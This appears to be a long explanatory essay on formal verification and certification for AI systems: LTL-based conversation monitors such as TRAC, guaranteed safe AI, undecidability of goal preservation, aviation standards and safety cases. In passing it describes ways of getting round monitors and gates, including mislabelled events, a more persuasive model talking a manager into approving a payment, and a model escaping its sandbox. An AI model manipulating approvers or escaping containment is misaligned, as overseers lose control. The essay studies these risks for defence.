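Stopping also isn't always safe. A payments agent can stop at any time, but a car in the fast lane needs an emergency manoeuvre, which requires its own proof with its own assumptions about the brakes and the traffic.

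### Monitoring the order of events in a conversation

A payment gate's events are easy to log, but a customer-service agent mostly produces text. A monitor that enforces "do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed" therefore has to detect from the conversation that a payment has been confirmed. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes TRAC, a system in which a language model labels each message with the events it contains and an algorithm checks the order of the labels against an LTL formula.

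The algorithm rewrites the formula after every message so that it describes what the rest of the conversation must satisfy. For ¬ship W paid, there are three cases:

- If the message has the label *paid*, the formula becomes "true", and the rule can no longer be broken.
- If it has the label *ship* but not *paid*, the formula becomes "false", and the monitor reports a violation.
- If it has neither label, the formula stays the same.

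The monitor stores only the current formula, so it works the same way whether five or five thousand messages separate the payment from the shipment. Language models that judge whole conversations do worse as events get further apart and as the number of rules and kinds of event increases. Alamdari and colleagues found that even a small language model, used only for labelling, could match or beat leading language models that judged the conversation on their own.

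For a liveness rule such as "every invoice is eventually paid", the monitor can only report that an invoice is still open. An extended version of TRAC predicts violations by sampling possible continuations of the conversation, and can then change the agent's input or replace its output. In experiments, this significantly reduced violations, and the agents still completed most of their tasks.

Alamdari and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, the algorithm's verdicts are sound, but these verdicts are about the labels, which can be wrong. Suppose a customer writes "I have sent the money" and the language model wrongly adds the label *paid*. The formula becomes true, and the monitor will never report that the agent shipped the product without payment. If the language model makes this mistake in 1% of messages, independently, the chance of at least one such error in 30 messages is 1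 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If the language model instead fails to label a real payment, the monitor raises a false alarm when the agent ships the product.

A company that uses TRAC should therefore measure how often each label is wrong, preferably counting both false positives and false negatives. It should also take labels from more reliable sources where possible. For example, the payment system's records are better evidence of a payment than the customer's message.

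### Keeping a record of assumptions

If nobody is responsible for checking an assumption, it can easily become false without anyone noticing. Ciliberto and colleagues address this in their framework for contracts between agents, where each tool call must carry a proof. Before signing, the parties review the evidence that the tools behave as described. They then record each remaining assumption and the person or company that answers for it.

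The travel contract sets a budget of 2,000 euros, and the agent has to prove that a booking keeps total spending within it, whatever answer the booking tool returns. This proof relies on the tool's description, in which the stated amount is the most the hotel can charge, including fees. If the hotel adds a tourist tax at check-out, the family may pay more than 2,000 euros even though the recorded spending stays under that amount. Naming someone who answers for the description gives that person a reason to check it and lets the family know whom to ask for the money, though it doesn't make the description true.

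Before signing the contract, both parties use remote attestation to check that the server is running the program that was proved correct. The server's hardware produces a signed statement of which software is running, so the parties still have to trust the hardware and its signing keys.

Gopinath proposed in November 2026 to keep the model, the assumptions, the required and permitted behaviours and the proof together under one version number. When one of them changes, the others may no longer match it. Moving to a new version requires, among other things, that the new assumptions are consistent with each other and that the system still meets its existing obligations. A new rule can't erase an earlier violation.

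Suppose the finance manager approves a payment on Monday, and the company introduces a stricter approval rule on Tuesday, before the agent has paid. The new version must specify whether Monday's approval still counts. Under Zabolotnii's proposal it would not, because an approval lapses if the rule, component, context, or reviewed input or output changes before the agent acts. Gopinath points out that recording a new version doesn't prove that the system still stays within its limits.

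### What a change invalidates

A safety proof remains valid after any change that only removes runs, because

Runs(new) ⊆ Runs(old) ⊆ P

Taking a tool away from an agent can't make it pay before an approval, although it may prevent the agent from finishing its work. Most changes, however, make new runs possible, and different kinds of evidence are then no longer valid.

| Change | Still valid | Needs renewal |
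|---|---|---|
| New language model in an agent | Proofs that allow the language model to give any answer | Estimates from logs, rates of completed tasks |
| Retrained steering network | The model of the vehicle | Proofs about the network and about the closed loop |
| New tool | Proofs about the code of the existing tools | Proofs about the workflow, assumptions about what the agent can reach |
| New group of users | Proofs about the code | Assumptions about users, error rates, accuracy of labels |
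| New compiler version | Proofs about the source code | Proofs about the compiled program |

A new language model can also undermine a proof that allows for any output from the model. The proof about the payment gate assumes that the agent can't talk the manager into approving a bad payment. A more persuasive language model could make that assumption false even if the gate's code stays the same. A language model that is better at finding security holes may also escape from a sandbox that held its predecessor. A company that rents a language model over the internet should therefore require the supplier to announce every update.

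A new tool can let an agent break a rule by combining it with a tool the agent already has. An agent that can read a company's files but has no internet access can't leak them. If the company then adds a web search tool, the agent could put a customer's data into a search query. This can happen even if each tool works as described, so the company has to check the new workflow as a whole.

A system's users can change without any change to its software. Suppose the company lets fifty branch managers approve payments instead of one finance manager. The gate still performs *pay* only after *approve*, but some managers may share a password or approve requests on their phones without opening the attached invoice. If the managers write in a language that the labelling model handles badly, TRAC's error rate also rises. The company would need to test how the branch managers handle faulty requests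 and measure the labelling errors again on their messages.

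## Could proofs of this kind cover general-purpose AI?

The proof about the payment gate holds for any agent because it concerns only events at the gate. A general-purpose AI also gives medical advice, writes software and designs molecules. Whether these outputs do harm depends on what happens after they leave the computer, so a proof of safety would need a model that includes patients, other people's servers and living cells.

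*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such models. It calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if the system comes with a quantitative guarantee about its effects. That guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

### World model, specification and verifier

One proposed example is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The world model describes how DNA sequences affect human health. It must include every future effect that matters to the specification, and should over-approximate these effects where feasible. Since nobody knows which model is right, the world model can be a set of models or a probability distribution over them.

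The safety specification defines how much risk is acceptable, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide through deliberation. For example, it might require the probability that a sequence helps someone make a pathogen to stay below one in a million.

The verifier checks the AI's approvals against the specification. In a simplified form, if W is the set of world models that nobody can rule out and r is the acceptable risk, it has to prove for each approved sequence a that

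for every w in W: P_w(harm | a) ≤ r

The laboratory makes only the sequences that pass. The AI itself can remain a black box, because the verifier examines the sequences it approves.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. A guarantee of 99% over 1,000 steps needs an ε of about one in 100,000.

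Somebody has to estimate ε, and an estimate from ordinary use may be far too low for an AI that searches for outputs the verifier will accept. If the verifier wrongly passes one in a million dangerous sequences and the AI submits ten million of them, about ten will get through.

### A claim to be the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because no matter how intelligent a system is, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

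Their plan covers machines as well as programs. "Provably compliant" chips would run only programs with a proof that they meet the required specification. In one scenario, terrorists use AGI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and release it from drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any of these stages.

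Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove much about large neural networks directly. They want AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof, while people keep control of the specifications. The plan therefore works only for abilities that AI can turn into such code, and open-ended conversation may not be one of them.

Something proved impossible in a model can still happen in reality. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password can break into a computer without violating the specification that nobody gets in without valid credentials, a requirement Tegmark and Omohundro consider easy to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program repeatedly accesses the same memory cells until bits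 in neighbouring cells flip. This breaks an assumption normally made in proofs about software, that memory changes only when a program writes to it.

### No complete rules for biology or society

Critics of these plans point out that biology has no complete set of rules that a verifier could use to derive what a new virus would do to people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterium stripped down to a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for weeks.

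Defenders reply that physicists know the laws behind everything in daily life, and that a proof doesn't have to simulate every atom. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a frictionless spring can move, so nobody has to calculate its position at every moment. This is true, but biologists know of no similar law that separates harmful DNA sequences from harmless ones.

Society is even harder to model, because whether a chatbot's answer does harm depends on what people do with it. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead voters if somebody posts it with a false caption. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism to model people without predicting which action they will choose. But if the model allows every possible action, almost any answer can lead to harm, and the proof fails. If the modeller rules out some actions, the proof depends on an assumption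 about psychology.

They also argue that an AI must be able to predict the world to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models are too. This argument is weak, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate enough for one successful plan, whereas a verifier needs one that is accurate for every plan the AI might try. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit, though explicit assumptions can still be false.

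A more promising reply is to change the requirement. A DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence that a biosafety authority hasn't signed. The proof would then cover the signature check, and biologists would judge which sequences are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise count among the easier goals a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, though a list of known pathogens doesn't cover new ones.

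Engineers can change the requirement for software too. Proving that an agent never triggers an unknown bug in any server on the internet would require a model of all those servers, bugs included, but proving that one server withstands every possible message requires a model of only that server. Inexpensive AI-written proofs weaken the objection in this case because they make it practical to protect servers one at a time. They don't weaken it for biology or society, because nobody can redesign a human body or an electorate to meet a specification.

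In 2024, critics also doubted that AI would help much with modelling or writing proofs before it became superintelligent. The proofs for 123 software libraries have since undermined the doubt about writing proofs, but they are weak evidence about modelling, which was the critics' main concern. Engineers designed the processor and wrote down how it should behave, but nobody has such a description of a virus.

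### Missing data about the starting point

Even with perfect rules, making a prediction requires data about the present state of the world, and that can be a lot of data. In 2024, researchers at Google published a map of about one-millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 million gigabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from data and making cautious allowances for what remains unknown.

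A verifier can allow for uncertainty about the starting state by proving the property for a set of possible states. A doctor then doesn't need to know a patient's exact condition if the proof covers every condition the patient might have. But the larger the set, the more likely it is to include a case in which the property is false. A dose of penicillin is harmless for most people but can kill someone with a severe allergy. If the records don't show who is allergic, the claim that the dose is safe for every patient who might receive it is false, so even a better prover couldn't prove it.

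Making proofs easier to produce therefore does not answer this objection. A failed proof can help decide what to measure, because it may come with a counterexample, in this case a patient with an allergy. But the counterexample appears only if the modeller included allergies, and the doctor still has to do the allergy test.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Suppose somebody has proved that a design for a DNA synthesiser is safe. A buyer can check the proof on a laptop, but can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench has the circuits described in the proof, or whether the factory added a way to bypass them. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer it runs on at all. Critics conclude that such proofs would be worth little without continuous physical inspections. AI companies might refuse these inspections, and giving inspectors full access to the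 hardware and source code would create security risks.

Defenders propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so it can no longer pass as genuine. They also want signed records of how each component was made and maintained. Remote attestation, which Ciliberto and colleagues use for contracts between agents, serves the same purpose for software.

Proofs that are easy to produce partly weaken this objection. AI could verify the code that checks signatures and records, which would remove one way to cheat. But engineers have to attack real devices to find out whether a sensor detects every method of opening the case, because that depends on the physical hardware. A signed record can also be false if the person who signed it lied.

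*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit. In its example, a coding agent has to update a particular service, which it can reach only through an alias that might lead to a different service. If the agent receives the same responses in both cases, its records are also the same. A monitor that reads only these records gives the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them, however intelligent it is and however many proofs it can produce. The monitor needs information from outside the records, such as an authenticated identity for the service.

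### What undecidability rules out

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) holds that proving an AGI safe would be impossible even if somebody could build a safe one, and suggests that the same is probably true of any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system. People often support such claims with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of the function a program computes, meaning any property that some such functions have and others lack.

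Li and colleagues apply Turing's result to AI systems that are supposed to keep a goal. For any program P and input x, they construct a system S that starts with the authorised goal and simulates P on x one instruction at a time. If P stops, S permanently switches to a different goal. Therefore

S keeps its goal for ever ⇔ P never stops on x

No procedure can always determine correctly whether a general-purpose AI system keeps its goal, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Several verifiers working together can't do it either, because a single computer could run them all.

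As Li and colleagues state, the theorem applies only to a procedure that must give a correct answer about the unlimited future of every system in a class that contains these constructions. A checker can still settle what S does in its first million steps by running it for that many steps. The theorem also doesn't apply to restricted classes of systems, or to procedures that may answer "don't know".

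For example, suppose a payments agent tests the even numbers above 2 in order and pays itself if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To prove that this agent never pays itself, we would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has done. But if the agent can pay only through the approval gate, the proof that no payment comes before an approval still holds. This property is non-trivial, and it can be proved even if the agent is extremely complex.

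The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could search all their states. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 states, too many to search in practice. Engineers avoid this problem by choosing designs that are easier to check.

Li and colleagues' construction shows that a system can have a safety property that cannot be proved in a given sound proof system. Suppose every system S that keeps its goal had a proof of this in some fixed, sound proof system. We could then check all possible proofs one by one while also running S and waiting for it to switch goals. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. Some defenders of proof cite Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that every safety property a system really has must have a proof, but the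 theorem covers only statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms.

Some safe systems therefore have no proof of safety in the chosen proof system. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule of never running an AI without a proof would forbid them. This is probably a minor drawback, since engineers can design a system with its proof in mind. A more serious drawback is that the rule would forbid useful AI systems for which nobody can write an adequate specification or world model.

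### How the plans have moved

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has tried to put guaranteed safe AI into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

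*Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026 by the programme's director, Ammann, explains two changes. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for modelling and verification. An international consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

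The programme still aims for AI that can help run an energy grid under quantitative safety guarantees. But many of the guarantees it now seeks are for things that AI produces, such as code and chip designs. Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds tools that help people check these. One open problem listed in the plan is how someone who receives a proof can know that it belongs to the system in question. The critics raised the same problem with the DNA synthesiser.

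*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and concludes that quantitative verification cannot yet provide strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. This conclusion is notable because the steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who all co-authored the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

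The Singapore document still recommends more research, including on proofs about AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain it. It also includes more ambitious work, such as turning some learned algorithms into code and building verifiable models of how AI affects its environment.

Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes research on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Proofs about that infrastructure could make it harder for thieves to steal a general-purpose AI or for the AI to escape its sandbox. They would not cover the harm a user might suffer by following the AI's medical advice.

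## What do certification standards ask of a formal proof?

Even a correct proof can help put an aircraft into service only after an aviation authority accepts it as evidence. Certification is a procedure in which an authorized body accepts evidence that a named version of a product meets stated requirements for a stated use. A certificate for version 4 of a program doesn't cover version 5, and a certificate for software that recommends an altitude doesn't cover using the same software to steer the aircraft.

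Civil aviation has the most developed rules for proofs about software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C, a standard written by an international committee, as a way to show that airborne software meets its requirements. The standard sorts software into levels, from A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Levels closer to A need more evidence.

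### When a proof can replace a test

Under the previous version, DO-178B, a company could add proofs to the prescribed tests, but it could leave out a test only if it persuaded the authority that its alternative was acceptable. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), usually called DO-333, sets out general conditions instead. It covers theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, a method that over-approximates the values a program's variables can take. Moy and Ledinot explain the conditions in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013). Their co-authors include an Airbus engineer, and several of the team's employers make or use formal verification tools.

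The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. A model checker can prove a requirement such as "the program is never in error state E1", written □¬E1, for all runs. A bounded check would presumably count only if its bound is large enough to reach every state.

Engineers must know, understand and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. They can sometimes use another tool to justify an assumption. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes how Airbus combines three tools in this way. The first proves what each function does, assuming that no calculation overflows and treating numbers as exact. The second checks for overflows, and the third proves that rounding errors are small enough to justify treating numbers as exact. Many verifiers of neural networks leave out this last step.

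A company that proves a property of source code must also show that the property holds for the compiled program that runs on the aircraft. Engineers usually avoid language features and compiler settings that make the source and compiled code hard to compare, and then examine the compiled code. Airbus was also introducing CompCert, a compiler proven to produce code that behaves like its source, which makes this comparison unnecessary.

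A tool whose results replace a test must be qualified under another standard, DO-330. The company has to show that the tool works in the setting where its engineers use it. According to Brahmi and colleagues, that setting includes the tool's options, the processor, the operating system and the libraries. This check might have caught the fault in IronFleet's build tool, which appeared when the prover ran with the wrong libraries. If only the setting changes, the company must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the company must work out which parts of the qualification still hold and renew the rest. NASA noted that formal tools had rarely been qualified, and it paid for trial runs between 2014 and 2016 that included two model checkers.

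EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. A manufacturer whose proof checker verifies every step of an AI-written proof could therefore argue that it has to qualify only the checker, not the language model that wrote the proof.

Testers also measure structural coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. Low coverage can point to missing tests, missing requirements or code that no requirement calls for. This measure does not apply to a proof, so DO-333 replaces it with four activities. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the payments gate.

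| Activity | What engineers have to show | A fault it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has a proof, and every assumption has a justification | The proof assumes that the bank ignores repeated orders, but nobody has asked the bank |
| Complete | The requirements fix an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output | No rule covers a request for a negative amount |
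| Data flow | Outputs depend only on the intended inputs | The wording of the agent's message affects the decision to pay |
| Extraneous code | All code serves a requirement | A programmer has left in an unused test function |

People have to do part of the last activity by reading the code. Moy and Ledinot explain that a practical tool would miss some extraneous code, and DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools.

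For the activity called "complete", engineers can check that the cases in a specification cover all inputs and don't overlap, but no formal method can find every requirement that people forgot to write.

### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus has used proofs in place of some unit tests for critical software on the A400M military transport and the A380 and A350 airliners. In a unit test, engineers run one function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the function's low-level requirements, which describe in detail what it must do. In what Airbus calls unit proof, an engineer writes these requirements as logical formulas, and a theorem prover tries to prove that the C code satisfies them. Airbus started while the DO-178B standard was still in force, so it had to agree on the method with the authorities.

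Brahmi and colleagues show how this works with a real driver for hardware that copies data without occupying the processor. One function reports whether a transfer has finished. It must read a 32-bit status register exactly once and then return one of three answers. If b means that the "busy" bit is on and e that the "error" bit is on, the requirements are:

- If b, return "busy".
- If ¬b ∧ e, return "transfer error".
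- If ¬b ∧ ¬e, return "OK".

These cases cover every input, because b ∨ (¬b ∧ e) ∨ (¬b ∧ ¬e) is always true, and no two of them can hold at once. If the designer had written only "e" for the second case, the function would have to return two different answers when both bits are on. Four tests would cover every combination of the two bits, but unlike the proof, they wouldn't show that the other 30 bits never affect the answer. However, the positions of the two bits come from the hardware's data sheet, and the proof succeeds even if the data sheet is wrong.

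Engineers who used unit proof still ran integration tests, in which the parts run together, because the high-level requirements were written in ordinary language and only tests could check timing and interaction with the hardware. In the later process that Brahmi and colleagues describe, engineers choose proof or testing for each function, and they test assembly code because the proof tool handles only C. In the small driver example, proofs could cover about 90% of the code. The tool completed about 90% of those proofs automatically once an engineer had supplied the loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats.

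Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, especially in maintenance, because the tool can repeat a proof after a change. Airbus had hoped to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Brahmi and colleagues had no definite measurements yet but expected to save about 50% on the first two projects.

These were theorem-proving tools. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* also applies model checking to a flight guidance system, but as an illustration, not a complete certification.

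### Why trained networks fit badly

A reviewer of the Airbus driver can trace the line of code that tests the "busy" bit to the requirement behind it, but nobody can do the same for a number inside a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that much of a network's intended behaviour comes from training data rather than written requirements. Coverage is also uninformative for neural networks, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%.

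A trained steering network is a fixed function, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Non-determinism, which some writers give as the reason the standards fail for AI, is therefore a property of a language model that picks its words at random, but not of a steering network. The bigger problem is the lack of detailed requirements, as the four activities in DO-333 show. For a network that reads camera images, a verifier may be able to prove a narrow property, such as stability under small changes to the pixels. But nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image, so the requirements can't be complete. Nearly every pixel can influence every output, so a reviewer analyzing data flow will find little to confirm or object to. Reviewers also can't say which of the network's numbers are extraneous.

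The ACAS Xu networks are an exception because they imitate a table that already lists the right scores. Most designers use a network because they have no such table.

### New rules for aircraft and cars

EASA has responded with learning assurance, meaning planned steps to find and correct errors in the training process. The applicant has to document the data, test the network on independent data and give measurable bounds on how well its performance carries over to new inputs. EASA published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none in level A or B components.

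In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual fields of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and systems that may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on August 12.

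Formal proof may have a place in this guidance, but its role is not settled. In 2023, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace reported on ForMuLA, a joint project that used formal methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They concluded that such methods can help meet objectives for stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues still described formal methods as something EASA was exploring. EASA's summary for the 2026 conference lists the evidence authorities should expect, including validation results, robustness tests and monitoring in use, but does not mention proof.

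The FAA has started with individual projects. It agreed with Collins on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. This is a level D function, one of the least critical, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say that the company's initial submission described the network's design, training data and test results. For future networks, the FAA wants requirements on several characteristics, including expected error and sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly). A proof can bound sensitivity over a region of inputs, but it can't establish expected error, which depends on how often each input occurs in flight.

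Both authorities are also helping to develop a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026, and supporting documents are due in June 2027. The first issue will cover only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. The committee describes its approach as "performance-based", with thresholds for acceptable error.

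A proof would be most useful at levels A and B, where a rare error can kill people and tests are least able to rule it out, but the joint standard excludes those levels. Airbus could use unit proof for critical software because the authorities already knew how to certify such software by testing, and could therefore judge whether a proof was at least as good. They have no accepted method to compare a proof with for a neural network at level A.

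ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The properties include stability under small changes to the input, and reachability, which concerns the states that a system controlled by a network can enter. Somebody still has to decide which inputs a proof must cover and how much robustness a particular product needs.

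In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI and safety for road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it must give a reasoned argument that an AI component is safe enough, and a proof can be part of the evidence. Guidance from the University of York treats testing and analysis of the network as alternative sources of evidence. But the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* warns that, whichever method engineers use, assumptions about the surroundings are hard to specify and verify.

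### Conformity assessment and audits

The EU's AI Act extends a procedure like certification to many other products. Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, its provider must show that it conforms to the Act, a process called conformity assessment. Depending on the system, the provider uses its own internal checks or works with a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated.

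The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed these duties. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standards for risk management and quality management, prEN 18228 and prEN 18286, were still unfinished in December 2025.

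The Act's list of technical documentation includes test logs and test reports but doesn't mention formal proofs. Buscemi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements into 66 concrete checks, of which 53 are "controls", such as confirming that the provider keeps logs, and 13 are "tests", such as attacking the system to find weaknesses. Their scheme has no category for proofs, but it cites ISO/IEC 24029-2 as a reference for evidence about performance and robustness, so a provider could probably submit a proof as part of that evidence.

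A provider may therefore offer a proof, but it gains little by doing so. Airbus saves money because unit proof replaces unit tests. The AI Act has no counterpart to DO-333 specifying which tests a provider may omit, so a proof about a high-risk system is an extra cost. The harmonised standards could change this by specifying when a proof is enough. For example, a proof that nobody can switch off an AI system's log could replace some tests of the logging software.

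Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits examine a company, whereas a certificate applies to one version of a product. The law doesn't require a proof, but a developer could show the auditor one about the software that confines its AI models. The auditor would then have to check whether the company used that software and whether it changed the software after the proof.

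### Does aviation's experience carry over to AI governance?

Zietsman (2026) argues in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that AI governance should borrow three practices from aviation: linking every requirement to evidence, stating the conditions under which an approval remains valid, and deciding in advance what evidence will be sufficient. Zietsman accepts that these practices do not work for AI systems themselves, but holds that they can work for the documents that govern those systems, such as a system prompt (a company's standing instructions to a language model) or a policy on what an agent may do. These documents are fixed texts, so people can check them before the AI system runs.

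This argument is strongest on expiry. Under DO-330, a company that uses a qualified tool in a new setting has to show that the qualification still applies. Companies usually treat a system prompt as valid until something goes wrong. Zietsman sampled 34 governance documents and found that none stated when the document should be reviewed. If a payments policy required a review whenever the approvers change, for example, someone would have to review it when fifty branch managers took over approvals from one finance manager. This would help even if the language model did not obey the policy, because people carry out the review.

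Zietsman adds that gaps in a prompt are easy to miss. A programmer working from an incomplete requirement may notice the gap and ask about it, whereas a language model may fill it with a guess.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from a complete document to safe behaviour. In aviation, engineers prove or test that the code meets each requirement, and then show that the compiled program does too. Nobody can do this for a system prompt and a language model. A prompt can state clearly that the agent must never pay without approval, define what counts as approval and name the evidence to check, and the agent may still pay. Zietsman concedes that a complete document can't control the system as it runs, and claims only that it gives people a reason to review it. That is useful, but complete requirements do much more for an aircraft. A company that wants to prevent unapproved payments should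 put the rule in the gate's code.

The measurements add little support. Zietsman designed the scoring scheme, called PromptQ, and acknowledges that using it to find gaps doesn't validate it. The share of documents scoring below the threshold rose from 37% with five criteria to 94% with seven. But every document scored zero on one of the two new criteria, and the threshold increased from 2.5 points to 3.5, so a document that had just passed before could pass again only with a perfect score on the other new criterion.

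Aviation's record also supports the idea of complete specifications less than Zietsman suggests. Moy and Ledinot report that from 1992 to 2013, no deaths were attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly, but that errors in systems already in use tend to be in the requirements. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, noted that DO-178B covers verification, which checks software against its requirements, but not validation, which checks whether the requirements are right. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because its design allowed it to act on a faulty reading from a single sensor. Linking every requirement to code and evidence does not reveal such a mistake.

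## How much should a formal proof count in a safety case?

Under DO-333, a proof can replace some of the tests of an aircraft's software, but someone still has to judge whether the whole aircraft is safe enough to fly. In many industries, engineers justify such a judgement in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

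A claim in a safety case is a statement that is true or false, such as "the agent makes no unapproved payments". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report or the output of a model checker. The argument is the reasoning from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim.

### One step in the argument

For the payments agent, the main claim might be that no money leaves the company's account unless the finance manager has approved the payment. That claim depends on at least six smaller claims, and the model checker's report is evidence for only one of them.

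| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The formula captures what the company wants | Example runs, reviewed by an accountant |
| The model satisfies the formula | The model checker's report |
| The checker reports only true results as proved | A second checker, tests on models with known faults |
| The running gate behaves like the model | A refinement proof, replayed logs |
| Only the gate can use the bank credentials | Failed attempts by security testers to reach them |
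| *Approve* occurs only when the manager has decided to approve | A separate approval device that the agent can't reach |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide the work similarly. Engineers first show that meeting the requirements would prevent the hazards. They then show that the specification fulfils the requirements, that the program fulfils the specification, and that any extraneous code does no harm.

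The claim about the tool needs its own evidence. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examined hax, a tool that translates programs written in Rust into a language for machine-checked proofs, and found three kinds of gap between the original program and the translation.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the hazard is impossible as long as every assumption holds and the proof is right. Whenever the hazard occurs, at least one of these must have failed. Therefore

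P(hazard) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails) + P(proof fails)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions. The failures don't have to be independent. If two of them happen together, the sum counts that case twice, which only makes the bound more cautious.

For example, suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something other than the gate gets the credentials, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the bank moves money without a proper order, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an error in the proof lets an unapproved payment through. The total yearly risk is 1.11 in 1,000. A proof ten times as reliable would reduce it to 1.101 in 1,000, and a perfect proof to 1.1 in 1,000. Halving the risk to the credentials would reduce it to 0.61 in 1,000.

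The proof is still worth having. Without it, the last term would be the chance that a programming mistake lets an unapproved payment through, which might be 1 in 20. But once the proof has reduced that term to 1 in 100,000, reducing it further achieves almost nothing.

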